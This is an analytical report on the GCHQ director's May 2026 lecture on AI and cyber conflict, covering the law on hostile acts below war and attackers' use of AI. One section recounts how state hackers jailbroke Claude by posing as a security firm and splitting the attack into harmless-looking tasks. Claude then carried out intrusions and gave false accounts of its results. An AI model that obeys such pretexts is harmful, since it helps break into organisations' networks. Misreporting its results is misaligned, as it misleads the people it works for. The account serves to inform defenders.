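# The GCHQ Director's May 2026 Warnings on Autonomous AI, Rapid Release and Weaponization

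## What the director of GCHQ said about AI at Bletchley Park

On 27 May 2026, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), gave the agency's first Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. GCHQ is the British agency for signals intelligence and cyber security. She warned that technology companies release artificial intelligence (AI) products with "untold consequences", that algorithms already serve as weapons in conflict just short of open war, and that everyone has a duty to secure AI as it gains autonomy. Each warning took a sentence or two of the speech, which also covered Russia, China, quantum computing, satellites and encryption.

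GCHQ intercepts communications and other electronic signals, and helps protect British networks from foreign services that do the same. It works alongside MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Most people encounter GCHQ through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and households and handles serious cyber incidents. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said earlier in 2026 that it was dealing with about four nationally significant attacks a week, according to LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good*. The National Cyber Force, which dates from 2020, carries out offensive work. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the partners named in National Cyber Force's *About us*. Keast-Butler, whose agency therefore helps to use the kind of cyber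 weapons she discussed, said in the lecture that the force mounts operations "every single day".

She is a mathematician and former deputy head of MI5. GCHQ (2023) announced her as its 17th director and the first woman in the post. She told an audience of journalists, academics, officials and security specialists that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public. Sims reported in *UK stands at "moment of consequence" warns GCHQ director* that GCHQ wants the lecture to be a yearly event at which the director gives the agency's view of current threats. The agency sent themes and quotations to the media beforehand, which Lunden (2026), in *UK's intelligence chief eyes Russia and China as the major cyberthreats*, took as a sign of what the government wanted to stress. GCHQ later published the speech as delivered on its website, and ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against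 Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) also carries it in full.

### The AI passages in order

After a tribute to Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director, Keast-Butler said that Britain and its allies have a "narrowing window" in which to stay ahead in technology and data. She said warfare is becoming "increasingly data-driven, AI-enabled, and automated in conflicts from Ukraine to Iran". Technology companies, she said, are bringing out AI products remarkably fast and "with untold consequences", as algorithms become weapons, "often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". (The threshold is, roughly, the level of force at which a hostile act counts as an armed attack.) She also said that China is now a technology superpower. She gave no example of a weaponized algorithm and went on to talk about data, which becomes more valuable as AI extracts more from it.

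She returned to AI when she recalled that Bletchley Park had hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Since then, she said, there had been an "ever faster pace of model releases, increasingly sophisticated agents, and greater system autonomy". An AI agent is a model connected to software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The software around it performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next action. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or a person or a preset limit stops it. Autonomy is the share of that work done without a person choosing or approving each step. The same model has little autonomy if it needs approval for every command and a good deal if it is left to work overnight, so the amount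 depends on what its operator permits as well as on how capable the model is.

Keast-Butler then said that the latest frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is "rapidly unearthing fault lines in technologies our society relies on every single day". These fault lines are vulnerabilities, flaws in software or its setup that an attacker can use. A model doesn't have to be built for hacking to be useful to hackers, because a system that reads and writes code well can also find mistakes in it. The software's maker can issue a patch if it learns of a flaw first, but an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it to break in.

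She did not name a model. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* mentioned a likely candidate, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can uncover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in commonly used software. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force' with offensive, defensive ramifications* cited recent findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, that the newest models had passed earlier benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities on their own. So there was public evidence for this claim in May, though she cited none.

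She then turned from the flaws to the remedy, saying that businesses must act immediately and that GCHQ itself is putting frontier AI into its work "responsibly and ethically", to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and search large bodies of data. After listing these uses, she said that "AI is an unstoppable force with great opportunity", but also one with risks. As AI becomes more autonomous, she said, "we all have an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good", for the sake of national security, the economy and "our way of life". She did not explain "intergenerational", but presumably meant that people now alive owe this duty to those who come after them.

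The director then spoke largely about quantum computing, space and Russia, and returned to AI, mostly by implication, in her closing appeals. She said households should replace passwords with passkeys, login credentials held on a person's device, and society at large should be "hardwiring security into new technologies". GCHQ has new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories, again unnamed, and she told the companies in the room that everyone must "anticipate and drive advancements, together, at the speed of the frontier". Near the end she said that "we must go as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open", and that people "from boardrooms to living rooms" can each help to defend against threats and prepare for escalation. The line about speed concerns how Britain should meet a dangerous moment and does not mention AI, but it is reasonable to think she also had AI in mind, because she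 had just asked technology firms to work at the speed of the frontier.

The director also said that Russia is stepping up its daily "hybrid activity" against Britain and Europe, with targets ranging from undersea cables to elections and public trust. She said China has sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities and understands the strategic value of data. She added that GCHQ has drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defense in which AI agents would work at machine speed.

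### The argument rebuilt

Keast-Butler did not set these remarks out as an argument, and some of them lie far apart in the speech. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Technology companies release AI products quickly, and nobody can yet tell what all the consequences will be. (Assertion.)
2. Hostile actors use algorithms as weapons, often just below the level of open war. (Assertion; she does not name the actors in this sentence.)
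3. Models appear ever faster, agents improve, and AI systems act with more autonomy. (Assertion, with the 2023 summit as the only point of comparison.)
4. The latest models are exposing flaws in technology that everyone depends on. (Assertion, though evidence existed outside the speech.)
5. AI is unstoppable and brings both opportunity and risk. (The first half is assertion. The opportunity has some support in GCHQ's own uses of AI.)
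6. Those who prepare early for a danger they can foresee do better than those who wait. (Supported, by a historical example.)
7. Therefore everyone has a duty to harness AI and to secure it, and should begin now. (Conclusion.)

Keast-Butler never states the sixth step outright, but it has the most support. In January 1939 Denniston wrote to the head of Newnham College, a women's college in Cambridge, to ask for its best talent, and some months later he moved his operation to Bletchley Park. She returns to his example several times. It is a good story about foresight, but Denniston turned out to be right about what was coming, and his story does not show whether the danger from AI will take the form she expects.

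She gave much less evidence for the second step. It would fit most naturally in the passage on Russia, which she introduced by asking how the changing technology "landscape" meets present threats, and which she labelled "the grey zone between peace and war". She lists cables, pipelines, smuggled technology, cyber attacks, sabotage and assassination attempts there, but connects none of them with AI. She does place AI in the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran, but those are open wars. The speech therefore contains no example of AI being used in hostile acts short of open war. An intelligence chief may well know of cases that she cannot disclose, so the gap does not count against the claim, but anyone who wants to check it has to look elsewhere.

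The director uses the word "unstoppable" only once, but it is important to her argument. If governments or companies could halt AI or slow it considerably, she would have had to explain why harnessing it is better. Calling AI unstoppable, whether or not that is true, rules out the alternative without giving a reason.

The argument also shifts from companies and their products in the first step to a duty that belongs to "we all" in the conclusion. Keast-Butler did say that she needs businesses to act, because their security is part of the "front-line defence of our nation", but she meant businesses in general, the ones that attackers break into. She spoke of the firms that build frontier models mainly as partners, and did not say what share of the duty is theirs.

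### How reporters joined separate sentences

Many readers learned of the lecture through the Associated Press (AP). AP's first version, published by KSAT as *UK cyberspying chief says the West is between peace and war* (2026), opens with a sentence that describes AI as both "an unstoppable force" and a weapon already in use just short of conventional war. The two descriptions come from different passages of the lecture, separated by remarks on data, the wartime machines, the 2023 summit and GCHQ's own plans. Further down, AP quotes the two original sentences back to back, joined by "she added", as though one had directly followed the other.

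CyberScoop linked AI to weaponization more closely. Its opening sentence describes AI as an "unstoppable force" that allows technology to be "weaponized just below the threshold of traditional warfare". The reporter added the word "allows" and cut the director's "often" from the quotation, along with her concession that this is only where much of the activity takes place. LBC quoted the AI passages at length and nearly word for word, but put the one on faster releases and greater autonomy after the one on duty, reversing her order.

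The director described "algorithms" as weaponized, and an algorithm is any set of instructions that a computer can follow. The word could cover intrusion software, programs that pick targets on a battlefield or the systems that decide what people see on social media. She mentioned autonomy separately, first as a feature of recent progress and then as the reason for the duty. She did not say that autonomous AI is being weaponized, so combining the two points overstates her claim. The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*, reported from Bletchley Park, lists "the algorithms shaping public opinion" among the places where the struggle goes on. That is a sensible guess at part of her meaning, since she named "democratic processes" and "public trust" as Russian targets, but the phrase is not in her text.

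The meaning also depends on the word "as". Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* says that companies release AI tools at speed and "the resulting capabilities are being turned into weapons". On that reading, the products lead to the weapons, so slower releases should mean fewer weapons. But "as" can also mean "while", in which case the two developments happen at the same time and the weapons might not come from commercial releases at all. No other passage in the lecture settles which meaning is right.

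One warning in the AP report has no counterpart in Keast-Butler's speech. The first version said Britain and its allies "risk losing a conflict in cyberspace" against Russia and others unless they treat cyber security with much greater urgency. A later version, in Newsday (2026), warned of the West losing "the conflict" unless "citizens, companies and governments" do so, and Euronews (2026) repeated it. The closest passages in the speech describe a narrowing window for staying ahead, call for making cyber security "ten times more urgent" and picture people "walking onto the frontline without armour". A window for staying ahead implies that Britain and its allies are still ahead, which is a much milder warning. AP did not put the line in quotation marks, so it is presumably AP's own summary, or perhaps something an official said outside the speech.

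Officials also briefed reporters, and the five-year date that several outlets gave for the AI defense system comes from what Infosecurity Magazine called "briefing details." The lecture gives no date. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had already announced the plan in April. TechRadar's headline, *GCHQ debuts world-first AI cyber defense system to detect threats*, presents the system as a working product, but the agency had only a blueprint.

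LBC and *The U.K.'s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both quote the director as calling China a "science and tech superpower", but the full text has only "tech superpower". They were probably quoting extracts that GCHQ sent out before she spoke. The difference is minor, but it is a reason to prefer the full text to the news reports when the exact wording matters.

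### What the lecture leaves out

Keast-Butler cited no incident, company or figure when discussing AI, and she proposed no law on it. The numbers in her speech were for objects launched into space (over ten thousand in three years) and Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine (almost half a million). Her phrase "ten times more urgent" was rhetorical, as she gave no measure of urgency. She also did not talk of catastrophe. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, spoke in December of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI.

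The director also didn't use the terms "shared responsibility" or "governance" in the lecture, though both suit a summary of it. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrased her as saying that society should treat cyber resilience as a shared responsibility. That paraphrase is fair, because she said that "we all" have a duty and that "we can each play our part", and she addressed households, businesses, researchers and allies in turn.

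She said little about governance, which usually means the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use a technology. She came closest when she spoke of a general duty to secure AI "for good", appealed for security to be built into new technologies, and gave an assurance that GCHQ uses frontier AI responsibly and ethically. She did not ask for a regulator, licenses, or tests that a model must pass before its release. She mentioned the AI Safety Summit but did not say what it had achieved. Her remedy for the "untold consequences" of AI products was better security among the people who live with them.

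### The first reactions

News outlets led with different parts of the lecture. LBC led with AI, while The Record led with Russia's daily attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Fortune*, led with China and Russia and left out the "unstoppable force". UK Defence Journal, whose summary of the whole lecture is among the more careful ones, opened with the risk of miscalculation between states, which Keast-Butler said was as high as she had seen it in three decades.

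The sharpest criticism of the speech was unrelated to AI. *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China's aggression* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article of 28 May, complained that Keast-Butler had condemned Russia and spared China. The text of the speech does show this contrast, as she uses the word "aggression" only about Russia, while she describes China's "widespread cyber operations" and compliments its technology. The article blames pressure from Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government, which it infers from a wider pattern of British caution toward Beijing, but it cites no instruction to Keast-Butler.

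Many of the other early comments came from cyber security companies, which stand to gain when an official tells every business in the country to put more effort into security. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI told Infosecurity Magazine that "you cannot fight machine-speed attacks with human-speed defenses". Rowe collected two more comments. Graeme Stewart of Check Point compared modern cyber attacks to a fire spreading through connected buildings, citing the attacks on the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Keven Knight of Talion used the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, to argue that hostile groups often reach a large target through a small one. In NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2026), chief executive Mike Maddison called for closer work between government and technology companies.

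Vendors can be right even when they have an interest in the subject, and one of them criticized GCHQ. Jon Abbott, who runs ThreatAware, found the five-year wait for the AI defense system startling because, he said, frontier models will find and exploit gaps long before it is ready. He told companies to get their basic controls in order now. Of the five commentators, only Abbott and Titus discussed AI, and both addressed the speed of attacks. None of the five addressed the director's complaint that technology companies release AI products without knowing what will follow.

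## What "below the threshold of war" means

The phrase "the threshold of traditional warfare" does not come from a treaty. The nearest line in international law is the threshold for an armed attack, which a state may answer with force. It usually may not use force in response to anything less. Some kinds of hostile act below that line are lawful and others are not. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, insisted that cyberspace is not a lawless "grey zone". Keast-Butler later used the same term for the space in which Russia operates.

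### From unfriendly act to armed attack

The mildest hostile acts are merely unfriendly. International law has no general ban on spying, such as when a foreign service copies a ministry's emails. The victim can always respond with retorsion, which means unwelcome but lawful acts such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. States disagree about whether breaking into computers on another country's territory is unlawful as a breach of sovereignty. The British government thinks it is not, but most states reject that view, according to Lawfare.

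The rule against intervening in another state's affairs is much less disputed. The International Court of Justice defined it in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua. An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The court found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken this rule by training and arming the contras.

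Braverman said the rule could forbid, for example, cyber operations that shut down hospital computers, tamper with vote-counting systems or stop power stations from operating. She also read "coercion" broadly. In her view, it can include depriving a government of control over a matter that is its own to decide, whereas a narrow reading requires the attacker to force the government to do something or refrain from it. She conceded that the boundaries of coercion are not yet settled.

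The next category is the use of force, which Article 2(4) of the United Nations (UN) Charter prohibits. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) states that a cyber operation can count as force if its effects are the same as or similar to those of a physical attack. Opening a dam's gates by hacking its controls would be judged like blowing the gates open.

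Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defense against an armed attack, which is graver than other uses of force. In the Nicaragua case, the Court distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident" by its "scale and effects". It also held that arming rebels may be a use of force but is not an armed attack. A state can therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to use force in self-defense. The United States has long disagreed, holding that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. Britain applies the Court's test to cyber operations and looks at physical destruction, injury and death, "actual or anticipated".

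The *Tallinn Manual* is more detailed. International lawyers brought together by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia began work on it in 2009, and governments and scholars use it widely, though it isn't binding. Its second edition, from 2017, lists eight factors for deciding whether an operation amounts to force, including how severe, immediate and direct its effects are and whether it has a military character. The lawyers agreed that stealing data or briefly interrupting non-essential online services is not an armed attack. They could not agree about an operation that causes enormous economic harm but no physical damage, such as crashing a stock exchange.

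The AI-enabled warfare that Keast-Butler mentioned in Ukraine and Iran is above the threshold, wherever exactly it lies. Once states are fighting, the question becomes whether an act obeys the laws of war, rather than whether it starts a war. Those laws require attackers to spare civilians and keep incidental harm in proportion. The same software can fall under different rules depending on where it takes effect. Russia's 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat was part of its invasion of Ukraine, but, as Braverman noted, it also disrupted wind farms and internet users in central European countries that were not at war.

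### How NATO treats cyber attacks

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally is an attack on all, and each ally must respond with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. The allies declared in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5, and Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, repeated the point in 2019. ITPro's *WannaCry-style cyber attack could trigger full NATO response, says Secretary General* interpreted this to mean that every member would have to come to the victim's defense, which is a stricter obligation than the treaty imposes.

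The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and never over a cyber attack. Albania considered asking to invoke it in 2022, after Iranian hackers crippled its government services, but decided against it. The usual response is closer to NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), which condemned the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for hacking several members and expressed solidarity.

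### Why a state stays below the line

An attacker who stays below the threshold limits what the victim may lawfully do. The Court ruled in the Nicaragua case that other states have no right to join in an armed response to anything short of an armed attack. The victim itself can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling the servers behind an intrusion. But it may take them only against the responsible state, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. They must be proportionate and, on the British view, must not involve force.

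All this assumes that the victim knows who did it. A state is responsible for its own agencies and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, but control is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had paid and equipped the contras, yet the Court refused to hold it responsible for their abuses without proof that it had effective control of the operations in question. A government that works through criminal gangs or "patriotic" hackers can exploit that standard. Accusers have no general legal duty to publish their evidence, so the public often has to take an attribution on trust.

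Small harms also add up when an attacker steals, disrupts and intimidates for years without committing any single act that would justify a forceful reply. The British government holds that a pattern of cyber activity may amount to a wrongful act that justifies a response. NATO's leaders went further in 2021, when they said that cumulative cyber attacks might in some circumstances count as an armed attack. Neither has said how many attacks would meet its standard.

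### The attack on Poland's power grid

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the farms, the attackers corrupted or wiped control equipment, much of which still had its factory passwords. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data, but security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines.

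The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, they got in from a hacked wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used, and shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators restored the controllers from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power.

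The case shows how slow attribution can be. The smaller plant's staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* recounts that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the wider attack to Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, while CERT Polska traced the servers and routers to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 on 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack. Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

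The UK government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. The public evidence, including Polish technical findings, supports a threat to heating much better than a threat to power. The large plant heats almost half a million customers, and CERT Polska reported that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid. But the plant also produces electricity, and a Polish minister said at the time that the country had come "very close" to a blackout, so the British figure may rest on evidence that neither government has released.

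This attack was clearly more than an unfriendly act. On Braverman's broad reading, intervention is the easiest label to defend. Braverman's list of likely unlawful interventions includes preventing power generation, which the attackers briefly did at the smaller plant. A skeptic could reply that Poland never lost control of its energy supply and that a failed attempt at coercion is not coercion. The attack was arguably also a use of force, because the hackers damaged some equipment beyond repair, as physical sabotage might have done.

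The cyberattack was not an armed attack on any ordinary reading of "scale and effects", since no deaths or injuries were reported and the one outage was short. But Britain counts anticipated harm as well as actual harm, and CERT Polska concluded that the attackers meant to cut off heat at the large plant. If they had succeeded for several days in midwinter, people might have died, and it would have been much harder to say whether the attack was below the threshold. Security software on the plant's computers may therefore have helped keep it there.

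The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* condemned "disruptive sabotage operations", and the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) referred to violations of international law without specifying a rule. Neither document mentioned force or armed attack, nor did the British announcement. The response was sanctions. Britain listed 24 people and organizations, including GRU officers and people behind a pro-Kremlin media company, but did not identify any of them as members of Centre 16.

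The only reported use of AI was at the manufacturing company, where the hackers used a different wiper. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote one of the wiper's functions, because the code differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments. The function overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but was so inefficient that overwriting the whole file would have been quicker. The hackers automated some of the sabotage at the energy sites, damaging devices in the order of their network addresses, but an ordinary script can do that. The attack was a serious hostile act below the threshold of war, and AI played little part in it.

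### What AI could change

AI could reduce the work such operations take. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers spent about a week scanning the network and trying to log in to equipment before they struck, and much of that is tedious work that AI agents are good at. According to Новини.LIVE's *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*, the NCSC's 2026 annual review identifies the main danger as known methods applied faster and on a much larger scale, rather than new kinds of attack, and says people are still important in running these operations.

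Lower costs would allow more attacks, which could work against the attacker. A state that carries out a thousand minor intrusions instead of ten does more harm while keeping each one small, but it also gives its victims a stronger case that the intrusions together cross the threshold of war. Since nobody has said where that threshold is, the attacker could cross it without meaning to.

The effect on deniability is less clear. Investigators sometimes recognize hackers by their coding habits, and a language model could remove those traces. The NCSC's pessimistic scenario for 2028, in which inexperienced hackers get powerful AI tools, would also add suspects. In the Polish case, however, CERT Polska based its attribution on the machines the attackers had worked through and the traffic between them, which using AI to write the malware would not have hidden.

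### Speed and the risk of miscalculation

Keast-Butler did not connect her warning about the risk of miscalculation with AI, but AI could plausibly increase that risk. Suppose engineers find a foreign intruder in a power station's network. Spying and sabotage require much the same access, so the engineers have to judge intent from what the intruder does next, and they can easily get it wrong. The group that CERT Polska linked to the Polish attack was known for its interest in energy companies, but CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to it. If AI cuts the time between entry and damage from weeks to minutes, defenders have less behavior to judge by and more reason to assume that an intruder intends sabotage.

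Attackers can miscalculate too. The NotPetya malware of 2017 struck mainly at Ukraine but spread around the world and cost companies hundreds of millions to recover from. A tool that chooses its own next step could also do damage beyond its intended target. An automated defense system of the kind GCHQ has planned, working at "machine speed", should provoke nobody while it stays on British networks. But a system allowed to strike back could act on a mistaken judgment and cause an international incident before an official had seen it. Keast-Butler did not suggest that GCHQ's system would strike back.

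A fast attack does not require a fast reply, which weakens this argument. Britain and the EU took half a year to respond to the attack on Poland and lost nothing obvious by waiting. A fast reply makes sense mainly when delay could destroy the ability to respond at all, as in a nuclear crisis, and few cyber attacks threaten that ability.

The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyber attacks against each other, and most of the attacks were minor. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2019) offered an explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. They argued that a cyber attack is a poor way to hit back hard in a crisis because attackers need a long time to gain access to an important target, cannot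 be sure what their attack will do, and usually cause only limited damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found another reason for restraint in survey experiments, where Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a physical attack of similar magnitude.

If AI shortens the months of preparation, it weakens part of Borghard and Lonergan's explanation, and a government could have more options ready when a crisis begins. But AI gives the public no obvious reason to start treating a hacked power station like a bombed one, at least until people die. The older record may also be a poorer guide now that governments are less restrained. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the London defense research institute RUSI, describes an American shift from restraint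 toward a more proactive approach, and a similar change of tone in Britain's 2025 defense review.

Britain argued in its 2021 legal statement that clearer boundaries lower the risk of miscalculation. It has since been fairly open about which acts it considers unlawful, but much less open about how it would respond to them. When members of Parliament pressed the point at a hearing covered by The Record, a minister declined to discuss how the country might retaliate or escalate. There are good operational reasons for that silence, and it may deter some attacks, but it also leaves Moscow to guess how far it can go.

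## How attackers use AI to break into computer systems

A break-in usually takes several steps, from choosing a victim to stealing or destroying its data, and hackers have found uses for AI at each one. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. AI's share of the work and the quality of the evidence both vary a good deal from step to step.

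### From choosing a victim to taking its data

Attackers begin by picking a target and learning about it. This reconnaissance involves reading a lot of staff lists, job advertisements and technical records, which a language model can summarize in minutes. The NCSC judged in January 2024 that AI was already improving reconnaissance. Google reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that hackers working for several governments, most of all Iran's, were using its Gemini model for this kind of research. Spies still choose their own targets, because the choice depends on what their government wants to know. Criminals may hardly choose at all, because they can use a tool to search the internet for exposed systems and work out afterwards whether the owner is worth attacking.

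Many intrusions rely on deceiving someone. Phishing, a message that tricks a person into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, is one of four routes that together accounted for 88 percent of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest annual review, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The other three are flaws in public-facing applications, misuse of genuine accounts, and remote access services. Language models write fluent messages in any major language, so bad spelling no longer gives the sender away. They can also help people keep up a deception for months. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used its model Claude to get and hold remote programming jobs at large American companies, where their employers gave them passwords. Some of them could not write code or professional English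 without Claude.

Attackers then look for a weakness. The main change at this stage in 2026 has been the spread of what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents use ordinary hacking tools. Security companies wrote them for "red teaming", in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report what they find. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the frameworks searching for systems that anyone can reach from the internet, trying weak passwords, and abusing application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data from each other. A person could do all of this, but the work is tedious. The most capable models can also discover previously unknown flaws, though most attackers have little need of them.

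Finding a weakness and getting in are often the same act, as when a guessed password works. To use a flaw in software, the attacker also needs code that exploits it. Patches help attackers write that code, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed the patch is exposed. In May 2025 the NCSC expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks on it, which was already down to days. People rather than AI models mostly decide whether to go ahead with an attack. A careless attempt can alert the victim, and a spy who has waited a year for access to a ministry may not want to leave that decision to a model.

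The first computer an attacker breaks into rarely holds what they want, so they have to map the network, collect more passwords and try them on other machines. AI agents are well suited to this work because each step produces text that the model can use to choose the next one. They also make mistakes, as the Anthropic case shows.

The last stage of an attack is theft or damage. The NCSC found in 2025 that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models to process stolen data, among other tasks, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. This could matter more to spies than faster hacking does, because an agency that steals a million documents still has to read them. In another case from August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organizations and used Claude to choose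 which files to take and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000.

There is much less evidence that attackers use AI for sabotage. In the attack on Polish energy sites, AI probably wrote one clumsy function. In October 2026 hackers tampered with the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets and pushed some units above 50°C, and a second wave of suspected attacks followed in other European countries. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* recounts these attacks alongside the NCSC's warnings about AI, but gives no sign that the hackers used AI.

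### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

The best-documented state-sponsored case is still the one in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation, while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

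Claude is trained to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by telling it that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defenses, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They built a framework that passed these tasks to copies of Claude and collected the results. Once people had chosen the targets, Claude examined the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, gathered passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. It also wrote up its work so the operators could continue it later. Most of the hacking tools it used were free and well known.

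Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack or to decide which data to take. The company did not explain how it calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on what one counts. An AI that issues several commands a second will always account for nearly all of the commands, but people made a much larger share of the decisions that mattered.

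Claude also made false claims to its operators, a common failure of language models. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time that automation saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the hackers had invented nothing new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the group and check the account. Anthropic initially said the AI had made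 thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The lack of indicators is a serious gap, particularly because outsiders have to take the attribution to China on trust. Anthropic also sells its models to defenders and argued in the same announcement that they need AI, so the story helped its business, though the company also admitted that spies had misused its product for weeks. Later events have weakened Tentler's objection the most. In the autumn of 2026, the NCSC described ordinary criminals using free frameworks to do much of what Anthropic said a state group had needed to build its own tools to do.

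### Malware that consults a model

In the Anthropic case, the attackers used a model outside the victim's network to send commands into it. The November 2025 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes several malware programs that instead contact a model while running on the victim's computer. APT28, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence, used the most important of these, PromptSteal, against targets in Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter), hosted by an American company, to write commands for collecting documents and details of the computer. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the hackers. PromptSteal was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

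Attackers have a model write the malware's commands afresh each time to avoid detection, since security software recognizes much malware by its code and these commands are not in the code. Another program in the same report, PromptFlux, went further and used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that it would look different. Google thought PromptFlux was an experiment, found that it could not yet break into anything, and shut off its access to Gemini. Relying on another company's AI service is an obvious weakness, because the malware stops working when the provider cuts it off.

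Ars Technica pointed out that ordinary security software could detect the programs Google described, and that they relied on familiar methods. That criticism is fair for the experiments but less so for PromptSteal, which Russia had put to use. In February 2026 Google described another program that fetched part of its code from Gemini. Google had not linked the program to any known group. It also reported that APT31, a Chinese state group, had told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to analyze weaknesses and plan tests against American targets. Even so, Google concluded that state hackers had not made a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

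Russian hackers have since gone further, adapting and retraining open models for their own intelligence needs, according to NCSC observations reported in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. No company can switch these models off. A provider such as Anthropic or Google can watch what its customers type, but nobody outside a Russian agency can see what it types into a model on its own computers. The published cases therefore probably reflect which services keep good records more than which states use AI most.

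### The rise since September 2026

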